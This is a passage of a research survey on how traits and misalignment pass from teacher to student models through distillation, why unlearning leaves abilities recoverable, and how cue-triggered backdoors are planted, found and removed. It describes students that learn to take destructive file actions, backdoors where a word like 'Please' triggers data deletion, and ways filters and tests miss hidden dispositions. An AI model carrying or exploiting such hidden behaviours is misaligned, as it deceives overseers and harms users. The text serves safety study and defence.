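| Both Llama | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Both Gemma | 29.3 | 8.2 |
| Two different models (range over six pairs) | 0.8–2.1 | 0.0–0.8 |

### Why imitation can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a result about a single small training step. Suppose that the teacher and student start from the same weights, and that training gives the teacher its trait by moving its weights a small distance d. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

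s = η · JᵀJd.

The dot product of the student's movement s and the teacher's movement d is s·d = η|Jd|², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, unless d left the teacher's outputs on that input unchanged. If d was a gradient step that reduced a loss measuring the trait, then s also reduces that loss, to a first approximation.

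This argument covers one step from shared weights and guarantees nothing about the thousands of steps that follow. It also applies only by analogy to a teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt, since the prompt doesn't change the weights.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested training over many steps in a small image network with ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a student with the same initial weights to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student was not trained on any digits, yet it classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

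The gradient for matching the extra outputs overlapped slightly with the gradient for better digit recognition. Their cosine similarity averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive at 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part of each gradient, digit recognition accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. So a very small overlap can produce a large change if it is consistently in the same direction.

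### A direction inside the model

For language models, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour towards a trait when added to its internal activations. They computed one for each system prompt in much the same way as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado computed the refusal direction, but compared the prompt with a neutral one.

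Several interventions suggest that this vector accounts for most of the trait's transmission. When Blank and colleagues removed it from the teacher's activations but kept the system prompt, the resulting numbers transmitted almost none of the trait. When they replaced the prompt with the vector, the numbers did transmit it. Fine-tuning also shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as the vector, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the acquired preference.

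A vector for loving cats also has effects unrelated to cats, such as making some numbers slightly more likely. The student can reproduce those number choices by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. This would also explain why some traits don't transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector directly never made Qwen name the animal, and students trained on the corresponding numbers didn't acquire the preference either. Models of different families represent the same concept differently, so training on the side effects in one model's text does little to teach another model its own version of the vector.

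Liu and colleagues describe a similar process in terms of probabilities. For a number list r written in answer to a prompt p, they define the preference gap

G = log P(r | biased system prompt, p) − average of log P(r | neutral system prompt, p).

If the biased teacher wrote the lists, the average of G is a KL divergence, so it is positive whenever the bias changes the teacher's outputs. A single list's gap was only weakly correlated with its immediate effect on the student (between 0.05 and 0.27). But when Liu and colleagues sorted lists into ten groups by gap and trained one student on each group, the correlation between a group's average gap and the student's movement towards the trait after 200 steps was between 0.77 and 0.85.

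The gap also predicted behaviour in Qwen. Of six groups of lists from the malicious teacher, the three with the largest gaps led students to give misaligned answers 33% to 41% of the time. Students trained on the group with the smallest gaps gave no misaligned answers.

These two accounts are compatible, because both describe many weak signals adding up along one direction, but neither is complete. Adding the student's vector to the original Qwen model did not fully reproduce the preference for cats. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Llama students moved further along the measured direction after training on Qwen's or Gemma's malicious lists than after training on Llama's own, yet they rarely gave misaligned answers.

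### LoRA and shared initial weights

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the transfer to LoRA, the fine-tuning method used in most of the experiments on open chat models. LoRA's rank sets how many independent directions of change the added weights can represent. As Nief and colleagues increased the rank, transfer rose and then fell. In Qwen, the preference for cats was strongest at rank 8, and the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves were strongest at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three chat models.

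Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the system prompt used in testing. They fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When they tested the student with the same prompt, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves, compared with 13.0% without a system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's usual one. A developer who tested this student only with Qwen's usual prompt would have concluded that the preference had not been transmitted.

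Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer does not require LoRA. They observed it with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small model without chat training. They also observed it with plain stochastic gradient descent, a basic training algorithm, but only at a much higher learning rate than usual. Blank and colleagues had failed to produce the effect with that algorithm. Lawrence Feng argued in a 2026 post that the effect occurs at every LoRA rank given the right learning rate and enough data.

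In their main experiment, they tested what a teacher and student need to have in common for a trait to pass between them. They used families of small models that differ in their random initial weights, their training text or the order of that text. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, then trained students on the teachers' number lists under many settings. They also trained control students on lists from unbiased models. The table gives the share of students whose preference exceeded that of every control, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those students.

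| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

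Transfer was statistically detectable in every row, so it does not require shared initial weights, data or architecture, but sharing them made it much stronger. The medians overstate the typical cross-model effect because they leave out students that did not exceed the controls. In Pythia, the strongest cross-model results often came from long training that had begun to damage the student's general language ability.

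Most of the disagreement is about whether a condition is necessary for transmission or only helpful. Full fine-tuning transmits traits in a 160-million-parameter base model and in Kitkana and Arora's image network, but it has shown no effect in chat models with several billion parameters in the settings tried so far. Shared weights help a great deal, as the one-step argument suggests, but two models can also respond to some of the same signals without sharing weights. A newly initialised student lacks most of these similarities to its teacher, which may be one reason distillation into a new network can fail to transfer some capabilities.

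Self-generated replay has the strongest version of the condition, since the teacher is an earlier copy of the student.

### Misalignment under on-policy distillation

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether misalignment can pass from teacher to student, including in on-policy training, where the student never sees text the teacher wrote. They created teachers by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. Students started from the original model and trained on harmless prompts in one of three ways. In ordinary fine-tuning, students learned from the teacher's answers. In off-policy distillation, they matched the teacher's full probabilities on those answers. In on-policy distillation, they wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored each token. A separate model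 removed misaligned answers from the teacher's text.

The original model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of the test prompts and the teachers to 83.3%. These are the students' rates:

| Training | Varied everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5 | 31.8 |

On everyday prompts, on-policy distillation transmitted more misalignment than ordinary fine-tuning. These prompts asked for advice, tutoring, critiques and summaries on many topics, so they were closer to the teacher's bad behaviour than number lists are. Mathematics problems transmitted less misalignment, although there were more than six times as many of them.

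When Askin and colleagues removed the student's misaligned answers before each update in a test with Qwen3-14B, leaving 80% to 85% of the samples, the student became just as misaligned. The teacher's scores on acceptable answers were therefore enough to misalign the student, even without the teacher rewarding an occasional bad answer.

Another experiment varied which model supplied the probabilities and which wrote the text, and the source of the probabilities mattered much more. When a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring supplied the probabilities, the Qwen student gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time if that teacher had also written the text, and 51.7% if the text came from a model misaligned on sports summaries. When the sports model supplied the probabilities, the rates were 16.4% with its own text and 12.8% with the medical model's text.

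Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments suggest that next-token probabilities can carry a preference that doesn't appear in the text. Their students continued ordinary documents, with all mentions of the target animal screened out, while a teacher that preferred bears supplied probabilities for every next token. The students acquired the preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the effect. The teacher had been giving extra probability to words like "bear" at points where no such word appeared in the text, so filtering the text couldn't remove the signal. This fits the suggestion that Llama kept its over-refusal under logit matching because the logits contained a tendency that the saved answers didn't show.

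Askin and colleagues also ran the process in reverse, using an aligned teacher to train already misaligned students on the same everyday prompts, with no filtering. All three methods reduced misalignment to nearly the original model's level, even though the prompts had little to do with it. An aligned teacher could also do this when the text was the misaligned data that had caused the problem.

### Answers that pass a filter

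In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether correct answers to ordinary science questions can pass on a trait. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-32B to make opposite choices when pursuing a business goal risked harming people. On a separate test of such conflicts, one copy avoided the harm 24.9% of the time and the other 56.3%. Both still did about equally well on knowledge tests and refused about as many harmful requests as the original model. Tang and Yen then kept only the questions that both copies had answered correctly and used the answers to train smaller models that did not share the copies' base model.

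A Granite student avoided harm in 28.1% of the test scenarios after training on the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in 51.5% after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's. For a Qwen2.5 student, the rates were 31.0% and 58.7%. These answers contained no harmful requests or refusals. Tests with harmful requests showed no consistent difference between the students, so the attack success rate would not have shown the change. A second pair of teachers, based on Mistral, produced weaker and less consistent effects.

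Much of the signal was in about 2% of the tokens, at points where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. Schrodi and colleagues had earlier found that such divergence tokens carry much of the signal in number lists. Leaving the divergence tokens out of the loss reduced the difference between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and between the two Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random tokens made little difference. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect. Finding divergence tokens requires a second teacher without the trait, which a developer with one flawed model may not have.

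Filtering can fail for actions as well as for opinions. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026), the teacher was a Llama model fine-tuned to delete files and accounts. It wrote 400 plans for safe tasks such as listing directories, and the researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns such as "remov" and "wipe". On ambiguous tasks, students trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

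Part of that increase may come from distillation in general, because learning to write short plans can make a model act before it investigates. When Dang and colleagues let the models look up information before acting, this general effect vanished but the effect of the teacher's bias remained. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model. Results varied between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% on the ambiguous tasks. The filter kept 64 of the 400 plans in one run and 245 in another. Dang and colleagues point out that such filtering can itself leave a pattern in the collection that isn't noticeable in any one plan.

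Tang and colleagues found that number frequencies alone can transmit part of a teacher model's bias. They replaced every number in the training lists with a random draw, preserving only how often the biased teacher used each number. These lists transmitted 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Checking lists one at a time would not reveal this signal, because it consists of frequencies across the whole dataset.

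### Keeping the student close to a clean model

If imitating a flawed teacher makes a student more like it, a penalty can help keep the student close to its clean starting point. Liu and colleagues added a KL penalty while training Qwen on the malicious teacher's numbers. Such a penalty usually measures divergence from the student's starting model, which here gave no misaligned answers. Accuracy refers to the number task.

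| Penalty weight | Misaligned answers (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 99.9 |
| 0.5 | 26.3 | 99.2 |
| 1.0 | 20.1 | 96.4 |
| 1.5 | 13.6 | 93.4 |
| 2.0 | 9.9 | 91.1 |
| 5.0 | 3.6 | 87.6 |

A strong penalty blocked most of the misalignment but cost 12 points of accuracy, because it resists everything the student learns, including the task.

Liu and colleagues' alternative penalises movement along only one direction. Every five training steps, they measure δ, the shift towards the trait in the student's probabilities on a fixed set of test answers. The added loss is zero while δ stays within a narrow band around zero, and grows with the square of δ's distance from the band when it moves outside. This reduced misaligned answers to 6.4% with no loss of accuracy. For the owl trait, a similar penalty with shuffled animal labels worked almost as well, so the benefit may not depend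 on finding exactly the right direction. But the developer has to know which trait to measure.

In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) found that a general penalty works best early in training. They used KL(old ‖ new), the same divergence as in self-generated replay, with the clean starting model as the old one. They kept the penalty's weight at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then reduced it steadily to zero. Across five models that learned mathematics from animal-loving teachers, this cut the average rise in the animal's probability from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points and the average gain in mathematics from 23.0 to 22.2 points.

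The timing of the penalty mattered for a more visible trait, answering in French. A small Qwen model learned to solve problems from solutions written in French, and then answered English questions in French 74.6% of the time, averaged over training. The rate was 7.3% with the penalty only in the first pass, close to the original 5.5%, and 39.1% with it only in the last pass. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably make their models acquire misalignment, so their results cover only preferences and style.

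The early penalty failed to stop the transfer in Kitkana and Arora's image network. It slowed the transfer at first, but the student caught up as the penalty faded, reaching 49.0% accuracy on digits, compared with 55.3% without the penalty.

A developer who doesn't know what the trait is could try the method in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. They fine-tune separate copies of the student on datasets that the same teacher wrote for several tasks. The skills the copies learn vary from task to task, but a hidden trait should appear in all of their weight changes to about the same degree. If Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how the changes vary between tasks, their estimate of the trait's direction is S⁻¹Δ̄, rescaled to length one. This gives the most weight to directions that vary least.

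Amplifying the change along this direction made models mention the hidden animal in unrelated answers, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no effect on task performance. The calculation always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to examine what that direction does.

### Replay from a flawed model

All these anchors used a reference model without the trait, and the students also began without it. In a safety edit with self-generated replay, the reference is the flawed model, and the model being trained already has the trait. None of the experiments tested whether filtered replay can restore or protect a disposition while other examples train it away.

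The one-step argument suggests that, to a first approximation, replay on any prompt either leaves an edit alone or partly reverses it. Suppose an edit has moved the model's weights by e, and replay now trains the model to match its old outputs on some prompt. The replay step is about −η · JᵀJe, and its overlap with the edit is −η|Je|², which is zero or negative. It is zero only if the edit did not change the outputs on that prompt.

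In the subliminal learning experiments, a trait slightly changed a model's unrelated outputs. If a disposition has such side effects, removing it will also change some harmless-looking answers, and replay will train the model to undo those changes. Filtering out bad-looking samples may therefore not make the replay data neutral. Matching the old model's full probabilities probably passes on more of these side effects than training on its text, as it did in Askin and colleagues' experiments.

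Yet replay's effect may be far too weak to undo safety fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples show the wanted behaviour openly, while the replay contains only traces of the old behaviour. Fang and colleagues made a flawed model much safer by training it on revised refusals that the model itself had generated. Askin and colleagues also found that fine-tuning misaligned models on good answers from almost any area restored their alignment.

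A variation on Tang and Yen's design could directly measure how much of a disposition is preserved by replaying answers that pass the filter. Researchers could apply the same safety edit to two copies of a flawed model, using the same harmless prompts for replay. One copy would replay the flawed model's filtered answers, and the other would replay answers from a version of the model that never had the flaw. If the first copy kept more of the disposition, the difference would be due to something the filter missed.

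## Unlearning followed by distillation into a new network

In subliminal learning, a trait passes through outputs that don't appear to show it. A model's weights can also hold abilities that its outputs no longer show. Unlearning is meant to remove a chosen ability or body of knowledge from a trained model, but researchers often find that a little further training brings it back. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model treated with a common unlearning method regained the missing knowledge within 50 training steps, compared with 350 for a model whose training data had excluded that knowledge from the start.

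In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning methods fail to produce the right outputs. They trained a model towards ideal outputs, taken from a model that had never had the ability being unlearned.

### Matching a model that never learned Korean

They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another model of the same design on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell almost to zero, so the bilingual model predicted Korean about as badly as the English-only model did.

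To test whether the ability was gone, the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps. This used about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean in the bilingual model's original training. They tried ten learning rates and, at each point in training, used the result from the run that had recovered the most.

The bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the English-only model learned it much more slowly. A new model trained from random weights on the same English-only outputs learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The pattern was the same in a 300-million-parameter model meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

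A perfect match was not enough because the training loss, like the replay loss, depends only on the outputs, not on what else the weights encode. Training that started from the bilingual weights probably reached nearby weights that suppressed the Korean ability without removing it, so fine-tuning only had to undo the suppression.

Such hidden differences can last through many training updates. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared small networks with different training histories after 50,000 identical updates. Their average accuracies were 98.5% and 98.3%, but the measured difference between their internal representations had not shrunk.

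### Distilling a suppressed model

Developers rarely have a model that never learned the unwanted ability, so Lee, Foote and colleagues next used ordinary unlearning to make the teacher. They tried three methods, each of which also trains on examples of the abilities to keep:

- Gradient Difference raises the prediction loss on examples of the unwanted ability.
- Maximizing Entropy (MaxEnt) pushes the model's predictions on those examples towards equal probability for every token.
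- Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations on those examples towards a random direction.

MaxEnt suppressed Korean almost completely. The prediction loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 that a uniform guess over the tokenizer's 256,000 tokens would give. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. In the arithmetic model, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 1.3% on multiplication and division, and from 87.5% to 79.5% on addition and subtraction.

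The researchers then distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialised network of the same design, using the original pretraining text. The student saw Korean during this training, but the MaxEnt teacher gave nearly equal probability to every next token, so its predictions contained almost no information about the language.

For all three methods and both tasks, the students relearned the missing ability more slowly than their teachers, the suppressed models. Some were nearly as slow as models trained without the unwanted data. The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had dropped to 62%.

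A model that relearns slowly can still relearn. Even the arithmetic model that had never seen multiplication or division reached 50% under the same fine-tuning, according to the researchers' comments under their LessWrong post, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. The practical advantage of unlearning over filtering the pretraining data is that it needed labels for less than 0.01% of that data.

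### Damaging the weights and repairing them

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), starts the student from

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + αβN,

where θ stands for the weights, N is a set of random starting weights, α sets how much of the old model to replace and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the student is the suppressed model, and with α = β = 1 it is a new random network. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a common setting in the experiments, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains 6% of a random one. The undamaged suppressed model then acts as teacher until the student recovers at least 95% of its performance on the abilities to keep, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

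More damage made relearning slower and the repair longer. In the Korean task, α = 0.2 had a noticeable effect, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. It also beat several other unlearning methods, including UNDIAL, which uses self-distillation but does not damage the weights first.

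Shrinking the weights without adding noise (β = 0) could also work. Shrinking alone erases nothing, because dividing every weight by 1 − α would restore the suppressed model exactly. The gain in robustness must therefore come from the repair, which trains the student to reproduce only the behaviour the teacher shows. When α is small, though, the student's weights are still close to the teacher's. By the one-step argument about imitation, the repair would then tend to move the student back towards the teacher, perhaps restoring part of the hidden ability too.

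One commenter on the LessWrong post called the method "brutally expensive", since it used about 30% of the compute of filtered retraining to achieve half the robustness. The researchers replied that companies may have faster distillation methods and often distil their models anyway. Both sides thought that damaging only the relevant weights might take less compute. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) supports this idea, arguing that a large overall change in the weights can give a false impression of robustness, and that the change should target weights important for the unwanted knowledge and spare those needed for everything else.

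The method was less successful on Gemma-2-2B, a published model with two billion parameters. The researchers tested it on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity used as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. UNDO slowed relearning for both subjects and both unlearning methods they tried, but it also reduced general knowledge. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 55% to 49% with α = 0.25, and to 25%, the level of random guessing, with α = 0.6. The trade-off between slowing relearning and keeping general knowledge was about as good as that of the competing methods.

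Lee, Foote and colleagues attribute the problem in Gemma to too little training. They repaired Gemma with 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount used in its pretraining, whereas the small models at α = 0.6 had needed 20% to 35% of their pretraining amount. Nobody has yet shown that a longer repair would fix the problem in a model of Gemma's size.

### What an anchor leaves in the weights

The Korean experiment supports the earlier guess that suppressed dispositions usually survive an anchor, though it tested an ability rather than a disposition. The bilingual model kept its Korean even though it was trained to match the outputs of a model that didn't know Korean. Self-generated replay is even less able to remove a suppressed disposition, because its targets come from the flawed model itself and the new model already matches them when the edit begins.

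Distilling the edited model into a new network could remove what the old weights still hold, but the new network also starts without any useful behaviour that the distillation text doesn't bring out. If the text contains no harmful requests, for example, the new network may never learn to refuse them.

*Learning with Unlearning* (2026) combines removal and repair in a classifier that must forget some of its categories. It resets one group of weights, trains another to do worse on the deleted categories, and uses the old model as a teacher to repair the rest. It sets the teacher's probabilities for the deleted categories to zero. The paper notes that this hides those categories but doesn't remove their influence on the teacher, whose relative probabilities for the remaining categories still reflect the deleted data.

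### Leaks through the teacher's probabilities

A student model can pick up a preference for owls from lists of numbers its teacher generated. In those experiments, the teacher still had the preference, and both models usually started from the same weights. Abilities can pass between models under these conditions too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters, then trained a copy of the original model on the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated instructions. The copy's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Lee, Foote and colleagues, by contrast, had suppressed the unwanted ability in the teacher and started the student from random weights.

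Suppressing the ability in the teacher may be necessary even when the student is a new network. In a preliminary experiment with simple children's stories, the researchers removed examples of the ability from the distillation text but did not suppress it in the teacher, and the student still acquired it. The same filtering worked for Korean and English, probably because the two languages rarely appear in similar contexts.

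The paper's example is a teacher that has learned that a company has data centres in two cities. A developer could not hide one of them from the student by deleting every sentence that mentions it, because given the text "The company's data centre is in", the teacher will assign a high probability to both cities, and the student will learn both.

A suppressed ability can also pass to the student during distillation. The researchers made a small teacher model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and distilled it into a small student, but the student relearned the ability easily. They suggest that after a model stops showing an ability, its output probabilities can still contain enough information for a student to learn it.

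The commenter who objected to the cost and one of the researchers disagreed about what unlearning adds to filtering, though neither had tested it. The commenter suspected that RMU mostly makes a model produce noise on harmful text and leaves its other predictions almost unchanged. Distilling from that model would then be much like filtering out the harmful text, with the same leaks. The researcher thought that small changes in the predictions on harmless text were probably important.

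### Later tests on larger models

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a counterexample. The researchers used on-policy distillation to train Zephyr-7B, which had learned hazardous biology and started from its existing weights, with a teacher whose makers had removed such material from its pretraining data. Ordinary instruction data helped preserve general abilities. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on mathematics and measured accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, where lower scores mean less hazardous knowledge.

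| Model | Before mathematics training (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher without hazardous biology | 24.63 | 25.19 |
| Zephyr after RMU | 28.07 | 36.25 |
| Zephyr after distillation | 31.32 | 31.97 |

The distilled model barely changed after the mathematics training, even though it had not started from new weights. However, this training is a much weaker test than the fine-tuning on Korean, because it does not teach the missing subject. The distilled model also showed more hazardous knowledge than the RMU model before the training.

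Weak tests can make unlearning look more thorough than it is. *DUET* (2026) describes a model trained to imitate a teacher whose prompt made it withhold answers about Harry Potter. Telling the teacher to ignore its prompt raised its score on these questions from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the untouched model's 40. The distilled model's score rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. This shows that the behaviour no longer depends on a prompt, but it provides little evidence about whether further training could reverse it.

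*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that the unlearning methods that looked best beforehand tended to lose the most when the model was retrained on the forgotten subject. Zephyr treated with RMU started close to guessing and regained 27.8 percentage points. Another Zephyr model regained 16.5 points, but its general accuracy also rose from 26.3% to 54.5%, because unlearning had badly damaged its general abilities and retraining repaired them. A relearning curve is therefore hard to interpret without a test of the model's other abilities.

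### From abilities to dispositions

Lee, Foote and colleagues tested languages, arithmetic and hazardous knowledge, but not flattery or harmful compliance. There is some evidence that dispositions can return in the same way. In *RepSelect* (2026), standard methods appeared to unlearn a tendency to give harmful answers about animal abuse, but a single pass of retraining almost fully reversed the effect.

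Shang and colleagues' main experiment also tested a disposition. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, was pretrained on text rewritten to be safer, while the student was a model of the same size with ordinary pretraining. After distillation and instruction training, the student complied with 0.16% of harmful requests, the same share as the instruction-trained teacher. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised this to 5.16% for the student and 0.80% for the teacher. The rate for a comparison model with only ordinary safety training rose from 2.58% to 14.16%.

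The student lost its advantage over that comparison model once harmful examples replaced a fifth of the mathematics data, while the teacher remained much safer under the same training. Distillation had thus copied the teacher's refusals but only part of what made them last. The result for Korean was much the same.

Relearning speed may be less useful as a test for dispositions than for abilities. A model needs a lot of text to learn Korean, so relearning it quickly is good evidence that the ability was still there. A disposition can appear after much less training, as GPT-4o's misalignment did after fine-tuning on insecure code. A student that never had a disposition might therefore acquire it almost as quickly as one that still had it but had stopped showing it.

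In the discussion of the LessWrong post, one of the researchers speculated that distillation might mainly pass on the persona that later training had selected and leave behind others the model learned in pretraining. They were less sure about hidden goals or scheming, and had not tested either idea.

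## Behaviours that appear only when a cue is present

A suppressed ability can stay hidden until someone retrains the model, while other dispositions appear with just the right prompt. In these cases, the model behaves well in ordinary use but misbehaves when its input contains a certain cue, such as a word, a topic or a style of formatting. For example, Nief and colleagues' student model showed its preference for wolves mainly under one system prompt.

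If none of the replay prompts contains the cue, a low replay loss is no evidence that the cued behaviour has gone. The same is true of any disposition that the replay prompts miss.

A model can learn cue-dependent behaviour without anyone deliberately training it in. *Conditional misalignment* tests whether diluting insecure code with harmless data prevents misalignment. Even when insecure code made up only 5% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers if the prompt asked for replies formatted as Python strings, which resembled its training data. The paper also tests inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts so that the model will not misbehave without such a request. After this training, sentences similar in form to the request brought the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite. On-policy training reduced this effect but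 did not eliminate it.

Replay can also preserve a cued behaviour that never appears in the replayed examples. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han et al., 2026) reports that replaying clean data from an earlier task raised a small Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on that task from 81% to 88%, but also raised the success rate of a planted behaviour from 67% to 100%. The replayed examples were real data, but the model's own answers would probably have had a similar effect, since it had previously answered about 94% of such questions correctly. This behaviour was unusually durable, as two of the three other kinds that Cui and colleagues tested mostly faded despite the same replay.

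### Removing a planted behaviour with clean answers

A developer who knows the cue can use the same kind of anchor to remove the behaviour. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for backdoors, which are planted behaviours that a cue sets off. Their models start with a blank answer and fill in several positions at a time, instead of writing left to right. In one coding model, adding "Please" to a request could produce a command that deletes sensitive data.

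Let x be an ordinary prompt and x + c the same prompt with the cue inserted. The teacher is a frozen copy of the flawed model and sees only x. The student starts from the same weights and sees both versions. Training minimises

L = Σ_j KL(old_j(x) ‖ new_j(x + c)) + β · Σ_j KL(old_j(x) ‖ new_j(x)),

where old_j and new_j are the two models' probabilities for position j of a blank answer. Wang and colleagues set β to 1. The first term trains the student to answer the cued prompt as the old model answered the clean one. The second term is pure self-replay. It starts at zero, because the student and teacher are identical, and grows only if the training disturbs the student's answers to clean prompts.

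In the safety edits considered earlier, the edit and anchor terms could conflict. Here, a student can bring both to zero by matching the teacher on clean prompts and ignoring the cue. In the two-option case, if the old model misbehaves at rate p without the cue and p_c with it, the student's best rate under the cue is p for any β.

This changes if cued prompts also get into the replay, which could easily happen when the cue is a common word such as "please". If the replay trains the student to reproduce the old model's answers to those prompts with weight w, the best rate becomes

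q = (p + w · p_c)/(1 + w).

With p = 1%, p_c = 95% and w = 1, the student would still misbehave 48% of the time under the cue. When p is zero, the formula for this rate reduces to the earlier one for an edit that conflicts with its anchor.

The experiments covered 40 backdoored models, built from four original models using two ways of planting the behaviour. Training ran for 600 LoRA steps on 512 ordinary prompts without reference answers. On average, the cue's success rate fell from 95% to 1%. Another model graded the quality of answers to clean prompts from 1 to 5, and the average grade went from 3.57 to 3.56. The largest drop was from 3.76 to 3.38, in a model whose backdoor inserted unwanted content.

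The cue was hardest to neutralise in the two models where it bypassed safety training. Its success rate fell from 89% to 5% in one and from 87% to 4% in the other. Some of the remaining successes may be harmful requests that the teacher also complies with when the cue is absent, and this loss would preserve that behaviour.

Training on clean prompts alone is probably not enough to remove a backdoor. According to Wang and colleagues, the researchers who developed these two kinds of backdoor found that both survived ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. The new method also starts from clean prompts, but it trains the student on copies of those prompts with the cue added.

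### Finding the cue

The developer has to identify the cue before using this method. Wang and colleagues do so by scoring every token in a suspicious prompt:

suspicion = influence × m/(m + c).

A token's influence is the average of the five largest changes in the model's predictions for the answer when that token is masked. In the second factor, c is now the token's probability under the model given the rest of the prompt, and m is the token's probability when the whole prompt is masked. A token scores highly if it strongly affects the answer but fits poorly with the words around it.

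This method flagged 99.3% of cued prompts at a setting intended to flag 5% of clean ones, and it located the cue more than 99% of the time. It also worked when the cues were ordinary words. But it requires models that can fill in any position in a text, which left-to-right models can't do. The developer must also have a prompt that contains the cue. The method would be hard to apply where the cue is a general resemblance to the training data, as in *Conditional misalignment*, because no single token is responsible.

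### Training for consistent answers under pressure

For some flaws, developers already know roughly what the cue is. A model may answer a question correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer, or refuse a harmful request until someone adds a jailbreak (text meant to get past refusals). Consistency training teaches the model to respond to a prompt with the cue as it would to the same prompt without it.

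Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two forms of it. In Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, the original model writes an answer y to the clean prompt, and the developer then fine-tunes the model with the loss

L = −log P_new(y | pressured prompt).

On average, this gives the same training signal as KL(old(clean) ‖ new(pressured)), which corresponds to the first term in the backdoor method. The second form, Activation Consistency Training (ACT), makes the model's internal activations on the pressured prompt match those on the clean one.

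A preliminary test suggested that a model under pressure was still capable of the good behaviour. Irpan and colleagues copied the clean prompt's activations into a small Gemma model as it read the pressured prompt, and the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

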